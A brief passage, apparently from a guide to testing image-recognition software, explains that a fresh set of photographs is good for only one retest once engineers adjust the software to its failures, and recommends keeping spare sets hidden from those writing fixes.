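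The fresh photographs work for only one retest, because once the engineers have studied the new failures and adjusted the software again, those photographs belong with the old cases. It is sensible to collect more than one set at the start and keep the spare sets hidden from the people who write the fix.
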